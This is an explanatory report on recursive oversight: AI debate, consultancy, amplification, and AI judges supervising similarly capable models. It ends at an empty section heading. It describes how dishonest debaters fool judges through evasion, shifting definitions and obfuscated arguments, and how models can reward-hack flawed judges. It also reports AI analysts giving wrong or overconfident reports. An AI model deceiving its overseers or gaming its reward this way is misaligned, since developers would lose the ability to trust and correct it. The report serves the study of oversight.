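# Recursive oversight: AI systems as judges of AI systems of similar capability

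## What does it mean for an AI to judge other AIs?

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems with the help of other AI systems. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. In one such method, debate, two language models argue over a question and a judge decides which made the better case. The judge can be a person or another model, which may be weaker than the debaters, about as strong, or a copy of them.

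Developers need such methods because of how they train models. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually improves it by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure gives each answer a score (the reward signal), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly scored kinds of answer more likely. How much the model improves therefore depends on how well the procedure scores its answers.

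Some tasks have a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of any judge. A mathematics problem has a reference answer, and a program can be checked with tests. Much valuable work has neither. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the examples of summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Scores for such work have to come from a judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Since people are slow and training needs many scores, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments and do the scoring.

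*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asks the more general question of how anyone can supervise a system on "a task that you can't" do.

Human supervisors may also have too much material to read. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes a 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents ran for days and left over a thousand very long transcripts. Nobody could read them all, so the investigators relied on AI analysts. Although the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, their reports often missed key details, and many were wrong or overconfident. AI systems therefore already judge AI systems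 of similar capability, at least when there is no other way to get through the material.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's verdicts as the reward in training. Most of its appeal is that it needs no human rater for each answer and no hand-built scoring rule for each task. However, the trained model also learns from the judging model's errors.

### The debate game

A bare RLAIF judge reads an answer and scores it with no help. Debate gives the judge an opponent's view of the answer too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five steps:

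1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent trains to raise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two agents who are asked where to go on holiday, one answering Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge hears a single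 line of argument, which the two agents picked because they think they can win on it, and never gets a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

The debate is used for training, and afterwards a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument. The hope is that a model trained against a capable opponent will give answers that such an opponent can't refute. This assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

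Later experiments change the rules, which affects how to read their results. Michael and colleagues assign each debater a side, so one of the two always argues for a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a proposer, which writes a solution and defends it, and a critic, which may agree or disagree. Kenton and colleagues also use a solver and a critic, and score them by the zero-sum rule. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and if six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model plays both roles from different prompts, so it trains against itself.

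In machine learning, "debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. These methods have no judge, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish them from the game described here.

### Consultancy

An experiment that tests whether the opponent helps needs a comparison without one. The usual choice is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge sees two possible answers, one correct, and talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for an answer chosen by coin toss. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text as in a debate.

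Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a judge deals with a single expert who knows more and may be unreliable. Consultancy deliberately makes the expert misleading half the time, while RLHF may do so by accident.

Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss makes consultancy easy to beat, perhaps too easy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge this about their own comparison, since an ordinary model would argue for the wrong answer less often than a coin toss makes it. They therefore also test open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. Elasky and colleagues use the open version as their main baseline. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, add double consultancy, in which two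 consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Because the judge reads both arguments, any remaining advantage of debate must come from refutation. Beating open or double consultancy is much stronger evidence for debate than beating the coin-toss version.

### Three ways a model becomes the judge

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues used people as judges. Because human time is expensive, they also suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they did not think the predictor had to be as capable as the debaters. Its verdicts do have to match the human judge's, which developers can check by showing both the same debates. "Similar capability" here means similarity to the human judge, and a faithful predictor will reproduce that judge's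 mistakes.

A developer can also use a finished model, usually an older or smaller one, as a frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed while the debaters train. Kenton and colleagues think AI development could naturally go this way, with each generation supplying the judge for the next. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge itself solves 66.7 per cent of held-out problems of this kind. The other model starts slightly below that level, soon overtakes it, and reaches about 77 per cent when trained with rewards based on the true answers. The two are therefore peers when training begins, and the gap of about ten points opens during the training that the judge is supposed to supervise.

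Elasky and colleagues don't train any models, but they report the same kind of gap for five pairs of models. Their code problems come from programming contests, and their logic problems come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The figures are the share of problems each model solves alone.

| Task | Judge | Debater | Judge solves | Debater solves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | 65.2% | 73.7% |
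| Code | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 52.0% | 65.2% |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Logic | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 28.8% | 60.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are consecutive releases from one company and are similar by most ordinary standards, but the newer one solves more than twice as many of these puzzles. The pairs compared on code perform much more similarly, even where one model has several times as many parameters as the other. Whether two models have similar capability therefore depends on the task, and version numbers are a poor guide to it. Solve rates are also only a proxy for the ability to judge, since a judge has to recognise a correct answer but need not produce one.

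A judge that is no more able than the model it scores may still be in a better position to mark the answer if it has more information. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, a frozen judge scores answers against a list of weighted criteria while reading a source passage that the trained model never sees. Debate experiments often hide the source from the judge instead, so that the debaters know more. This difference in knowledge stands in for a difference in ability, which researchers find hard to arrange.

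Another reason to freeze the judge is that training it alongside the debaters requires someone to know the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does. This reasoning goes back to 2018, when Irving and colleagues ran their one experiment with a small image classifier as judge, which they trained in advance and then held fixed.

The remaining option is to let the model judge itself, or a copy of itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a simple form called self-rewarding, in which a model writes a response, scores it from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and then trains on the scored examples. *AudioRSI* (2026) applies a comparative form to models that reason about sound. The model writes K lines of reasoning for one question. A copy of its weights, with a prompt to act as critic, compares them in pairs, and a win counts 1, a tie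 0.5 and a loss 0. The reward for line *i* is its average result against the others:

R(i) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ r(i, j), summed over every j other than i.

With four lines, one that beats two of the others and ties with the third scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83. The method adds this score, weighted, to a separate reward for the outcome, so training does not depend only on the copy's judgments.

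Neither of these involves a debate, but an autumn 2023 update on debate research describes a set-up much closer to a debate judged by a copy of the debaters. Anthropic started both the judge and the debaters from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, with one model arguing against itself. The judge began with roughly the same ability as the debaters but knew less, because only they could read the story being debated. Anthropic trained the judge on questions with known answers and planned to freeze it later and try it on new tasks.

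When the judge is a copy of the debaters, their capabilities are equal by construction and do not need to be measured, but it is less obvious what the debaters can add. They can present evidence that the judge has not seen, as in the Claude 2 experiment, or do work that the judge has not done, such as tracing a bug through a long program. But if the judge and debaters have the same information and the same misconception, the rules of the debate do not correct it.

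### What makes oversight recursive

All of these judges produce a reward signal with errors in it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) distinguishes the true reward, R\*, which nobody can access, from R, the signal the developer has, such as whether a human evaluator approves of an answer. Random differences between the two do limited harm, but systematic ones are worse because a capable model can learn them. Anthropic compares the model to a student whose tests come from a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks, knowing that they are flawed.

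Anthropic defines recursive oversight as starting from an imperfect signal R and building a procedure that yields an improved signal R′. The procedure may consult AI assistants trained on R. Ideally, the developer can repeat this step to get R″, and so on. For example, suppose R is a person's unaided opinion of an answer. A developer trains a model on R, has two copies of it debate new answers in front of the same person, and uses the person's verdicts after the debates as R′. A model trained on R′ should be a better debater, and its debates could supply R″.

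The new signal R′ is better only if it lies closer to R\*, and nobody can consult R\* to check. This is why so many of the experiments use mathematics or code, where researchers can withhold the true answers from training and use them afterwards to mark the judge.

Debate is one of several procedures that could serve as the middle step of this loop. Another is task decomposition, which breaks a hard task into pieces that a supervisor can check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a third, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each more capable reward model helps train a more capable system.

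Researchers disagree about whether debate counts as recursive oversight. In an online exchange about terminology, one alignment researcher wanted to keep the term for methods in which weaker AIs help to oversee stronger ones. Another presumed that it would also cover helpers of similar strength, and named debate and recursive reward modelling. The first then suggested a different test, whether a method tries to bootstrap from weak oversight to stronger oversight, which would include recursive reward modelling but exclude debate. This test has some merit, since a debate before a fixed judge can finish without producing a new overseer. Anthropic, however, explicitly lists debate under recursive oversight.

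This report uses the term in Anthropic's wide sense, which includes debate between equals. The narrow sense fits badly when the judge is a model, because a debater trained in one round is an obvious candidate for judge in the next.

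## Why might an AI judge be enough to oversee systems above human level?

A judge weaker than the debaters can be enough only if judging is easier than debating, as Irving and colleagues assume. Their argument starts from the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a lying debater will usually lose to an honest one of equal skill, and training both to win pushes both towards the truth. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an answer once a debater has pointed it out, which is easier than finding it unaided.

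An informal game shows why lying might be hard. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog. One tries to convince a judge who can't see it that it shows a cat, and the other that it shows a dog. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, and they all have to fit the rest of the picture. Eventually the players disagree about one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once people knew how to play, although they never tested this formally.

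The full case for debate needs more than this one claim. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the judge in question, lying is harder than refuting a lie.
2. The game's equilibria are therefore honest. (In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy alone.)
3. Self-play training gets close to such an equilibrium and stays there.
4. Judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the judge can be less capable than the debaters.
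5. Models trained by debate end up about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. Otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the debate.

Any of these could fail in practice. For instance, training might cycle if both debaters become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. The argument also needs evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Self-play meets this condition by using the same weights for both.

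Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can achieve. They wondered whether people are above that threshold, and the same question applies to a judge model. A model could pass it while being much weaker than the systems it oversees.

### The example of Go

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays the board game Go better than any person. If it recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends, and then count the score. The game works as a debate about the recommended move, and its judge only needs to know the rules.

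AlphaZero's training had the same structure, with the rules of Go in place of a human judge. The program played against itself, and the rules determined the winner. Scoring games by these rules, which contain no strategic knowledge, was enough to train a superhuman player. Irving and colleagues take this as a reason to think debate could also train superhuman systems.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the rules of Go always determine the right winner, and no player can change the result by persuasion. Go shows that a judge with very little skill can be enough as long as its verdicts are correct, but it isn't evidence that a language model will judge correctly between two competing arguments.

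### How far a perfect judge could reach

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory to ask how much a limited judge could supervise if it made no mistakes. Complexity theorists sort problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so theorists treat "polynomial time" as roughly meaning "practical".

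The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is much harder. One such problem is whether a given number has a factor below 1,000,000. The factor is the proof, and one division checks it. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

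We now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, which reads a text and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject, and assume the models have unlimited computing power. In the table below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x such that" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

| What H does | Formula | Class of problems | Nearest kind of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the question itself | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
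| Checks one model's answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning with one agent |
| Reads an answer and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
| Reads n alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round game |
| Reads a number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | the same, with more statements | PSPACE | Debate |

The symbol ∀ represents the opponent, because an answer survives only if every possible objection to it fails. Each extra statement moves the judge one level up what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. At the top is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a process for exponentially many steps. The theorem behind the last row is short:

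**Theorem.** For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length solves L.

*Proof.* By a textbook result, every L in PSPACE has a polynomial-time program H and a polynomial number of statements n such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Let the debater who argues for "yes" choose x₀, x₂ and so on, and let the opponent choose x₁, x₃ and so on. If the answer is "yes", the formula is true. The "yes" side then has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has another good statement, and so on until H accepts. If the answer is "no", the formula is false, and negating it turns every "there is" into "for every" and the reverse. Whatever the "yes" side says, the opponent then always has a reply that leads H to reject. With optimal play, the side with the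 correct answer wins. ∎

The argument relies mostly on the textbook result, which works by repeatedly cutting a computation in half. A computer with little memory can run for an exponential number of steps, but its memory at any moment is small enough for a debater to write down in full. One debater states what the memory holds at the start, the middle and the end. The opponent says which half contains an error, the first debater states what the memory holds in the middle of that half, and so on. After polynomially many rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check.

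Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work through every possible debate, one branch at a time, and determine who wins. Irving and colleagues summarize the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by debate

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. A proposer states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, since two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. A critic points to a half with a wrong count, the proposer splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left.

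Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, use a small version in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The true number is eight. Their example stops at the numbers from 6 to 10, but it is easy to play on to the end:

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | How the proposer divides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 |
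| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–7, 1 in 8–10 |
| 8–10 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 8, 1 in 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | The judge checks: 9 = 3 × 3 |

The judge adds two numbers in each round and tests one number at the end. A range of a trillion numbers would take about forty rounds. If the proposer had said eight at the start, it could have given true counts in every round, and the critic would have had no false count to challenge.

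The critic's job is much harder, because it has to know which half contains the false count. That is easy for numbers up to 20, but for numbers of n binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which soon becomes infeasible as n grows. The theorem doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Most debates wouldn't be about mathematics, but the disagreement could narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function's steps, the reviewer challenges a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's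 documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

### What the analogy leaves open about real judges

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical training to solve everything in PSPACE. But the results show that, in theory, the judge need not be the bottleneck.

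Unlike the program H, a real judge may already believe a false statement when the debate begins. The honest debater's refutation may then rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since a debate follows a single line of argument, the honest debater may be unable to establish those premises as well.

A judge can sometimes decide a dispute without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, and the judge checks that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, which is reasonable. This kind of checking works for formal steps, but people constantly reason with concepts that nobody has formalised.

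Evidence that has to be weighed together is harder to handle. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part. This works if the parts combine in a simple way, such as addition, but it is unclear whether it works otherwise. Randomness is also a problem, because a debater describing a process with random steps can choose the outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

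A judge model might handle unfamiliar mathematics or a very long transcript better than a person. It still has prior beliefs, which may come from the same kind of training that the debaters received.

### Giving the judge more help

Debate improves the arguments that the judge hears. A different approach is to make the judge itself more capable by giving it assistants. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, calls his version amplification, or iterated amplification when the developer repeats it. It assumes that a person who can't answer a question Q directly can still break it into subquestions and could work out the answer from the answers to those. It goes like this:

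1. The person divides Q into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give A directly.
5. The improved model answers subquestions in the next round.

Early in training, the person is more capable than the model and can supervise it alone. By the time the model catches up, the overseer is a person working with several copies of the model. The hope is that this team always stays more capable than the single model it is training. Since human time is scarce, the developer would also train models to divide the questions and combine the answers. The overseer could then consist almost entirely of models no more capable than the one they supervise. Their advantage would be working on the problem in pieces, while the model in training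 has to answer at once.

In complexity terms, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, because recursion of polynomial depth also solves the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In practice, ordinary amplification relies on a person, or a model that imitates one, to think of the important subquestion, while in debate an opponent trying to win looks for it. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, a debate needs two statements: one debater names a place, and the other names a better one if it can. Amplification that compares the destinations in pairs needs about ten levels of comparisons.

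Recursive reward modelling also gives the user AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes it for tasks where an ordinary reward model is of little use because the user can't evaluate what the agent did. The method first trains other agents on easier tasks that help with the evaluation. For a long technical report, one assistant might check the arithmetic and another might compare the citations with their sources. The user can judge each of those jobs more easily than the whole report. The process can start only if the user can judge some of the evaluation tasks unaided.

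### An equally able overseer may know less

An overseer that is smarter than an agent can still give it bad rewards if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B. The overseer wants to reward the action according to U(y), how good it really is by the overseer's own standards. If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as any the agent could make, the agent's best policy is to do what the overseer wants. Otherwise the agent may find actions that it can tell are bad but the overseer can't, and training will reinforce them.

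An agent asked to paint an original picture might copy an obscure painting instead. The agent then has the information that the picture is a copy, but an overseer with equally good judgment about art may never have seen the original, and could find it only by searching through a huge number of pictures. Similarly, a program's author can know exactly where a security hole is hidden, while an equally skilled reviewer has to look for it.

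A judge needs the relevant information as well as ability equal to that of the system it judges. Debate supplies some of that information. Each debater has the same weights as its opponent, so it has learned the same things, and it has an incentive to tell the judge about them. But it normally can't see how the other copy arrived at its answer. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes. They think this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater might therefore know that its opponent is lying and still be unable to show the judge where.

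### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem with human debaters. Starting in 2019, they staged debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters, who understood the physics well, stood in for advanced AI systems. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but the early debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

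The dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. In response, the team made both sides state separate claims and devoted each round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words such as "the iceberg", which could include the air bubble in one round and exclude it in the next.

To stop this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what came later, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit later arguments. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs. It also seemed to help in practice.

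Even after all of these changes, Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a large argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from having solved the problem in another way, but it can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being false.

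They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks some number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
- So it has no prime factors.

One of the first two statements must be false. The honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could use that ability to find the factors. It can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the quick test is reliable. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, the honest steps will all be correct, and the dishonest ones almost certainly will be too.

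Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that a proof about a primality test is much easier to inspect than a claim about unknown factors. The physics puzzles worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. In two examples, less than half of an honest argument contained around thirty claims. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a detail, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

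This seriously weakens the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also undoes much of the complexity result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only compute in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. For such questions, one model could write out its whole argument and a program could check it, so no debate would be needed. They think the problem may also limit amplification.

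### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to leave no part of the argument unexplored. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer writes out every step in a form that a person could check. The critic then names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest critic can find the error by going through the steps in order.

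"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that for an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The honest debater can still win, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument becomes. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

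One version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the proposer, a model, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. The protocol requires the proposer to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say three in four. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if roughly three quarters of them agree. This works well only if small changes in people's judgments can't add up to a different conclusion. An open problem is what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions, which is especially pressing if the judge is a model.

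The main drawback of this method is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to follow can be far too long to produce in a form that a person can check. The debaters can then explore only part of the long version, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol from 2025 takes a different approach, and allows a debater to win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two debaters the prover and the estimator. The prover makes an argument, and the estimator has only to say how likely each part of it is to be true. A round goes as follows:

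1. The estimator has already given a probability p that the current claim is true. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Call the result m, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
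5. The prover gains or loses points depending on how m differs from p.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round there are no more subclaims, and a human judgment supplies m. If k is the number of rounds still to come, the prover's reward is

r = (1/ρ)ᵏ × a × (m − p),

where a is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator receives −r. The number ρ, which is normally greater than 1, measures how fragile the argument is. The stakes therefore rise by a factor of ρ each round. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

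Suppose a dishonest prover obfuscates by supporting a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the older kind of debate, the critic had to attack one subclaim, and nine times out of ten it would pick a true one and lose. The estimator can instead say that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true, which is consistent with the estimator's view that the main claim is false.

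Suppose the next round is the last. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that the estimator's probability of 0.9 is too low. The prover gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. On average it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Because the estimator has been honest about its uncertainty, the prover can't profit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

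Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a prover that is sometimes wrong, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error term that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an always honest prover earns at least 0.0625. A prover that is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most 0.05 plus η. As long as η is small enough, honesty pays better, so training the prover to earn more also trains it to be correct.

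The guarantee for the honest prover relies on two assumptions. Provability means a single model of the kind in training can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. Stability means small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

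Suppose that eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority, so an adversary who picks two at random always succeeds, even though each of the eight has only a one in four chance of being overturned. The argument therefore has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps fails if an adversary breaks any one of them. If the adversary picks that step at random, each step has only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 1,000 and the reward for honesty almost vanishes.

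The protocol rejects a true answer, along with the false ones, if every available argument for it is unstable. The safety half of the theorem doesn't need stability, so the drawback is that the system can't establish some true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

The estimator may also take a lot of compute. Its size in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to break its argument into a few pieces at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no usable way to train one, because its procedure needs the true answers at every step. Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training can find such an estimator. The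 paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent.

If this protocol works, the judge only has to decide one small claim at the end of each debate. A modest AI model might manage that even when the debaters are far more capable. But the theorem treats the judge's decisions on these claims as the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they have yet to solve.

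## Does hearing a debate improve an AI judge's verdicts?

Researchers can test fairly inexpensively whether a real model judges better after a debate. They choose questions with known answers, prompt existing models to debate them, and compare how often a judge model is right with and without the debate. Because no model is trained, these experiments show how good the reward signal would be at the start of training, before the debaters have learned anything about the judge.

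### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early successes came from debates in which the debaters knew more than the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the model judges could not but were otherwise about as capable. Given only the question and two possible answers, the model judges were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 54 per cent of the time after hearing a single consultant and 76 per cent after hearing a debate. Human judges did better in all three conditions, scoring 60, 78 and 88 per cent respectively.

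Much of this gain probably came from evidence. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right. A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, so the debates gave the judge without the story much, but not all, of what it was missing.

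Anthropic had used the same collection of stories in 2023, with a judge and debaters that all came from Claude 2, and found a much smaller gain. The untrained judge was right 67.2 per cent of the time without the debaters' arguments and 73.1 per cent with them, averaged over debaters at several stages of training. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could not respond to them. There was also less room for improvement, since the judge got two thirds of the questions right without help.

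A hidden text is a gap that a good quotation can close. A more capable system would presumably also reason better than its judge, and quotations don't help with that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine tasks, most of which hide nothing. Debate beat coin-toss consultancy on all of them. The more demanding comparison is with a judge that answers alone. On the text-only tasks where the judge saw everything, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, the result depended on the judge:

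- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging two copies of itself, did worse.

The paper treats the last result as uninformative about scalable oversight because there is no gap between judge and debaters. But it is the most important result for anyone who wants a model to judge its own copies. One possible explanation for it is that developers tune their models to answer questions directly but have rarely tuned them to judge debates.

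In the same experiments, when the stronger model chose for itself which answer to defend and chose a wrong one, the judge noticed much more often if an opponent argued back. But the judge also doubted more of the right answers when there was an opponent.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

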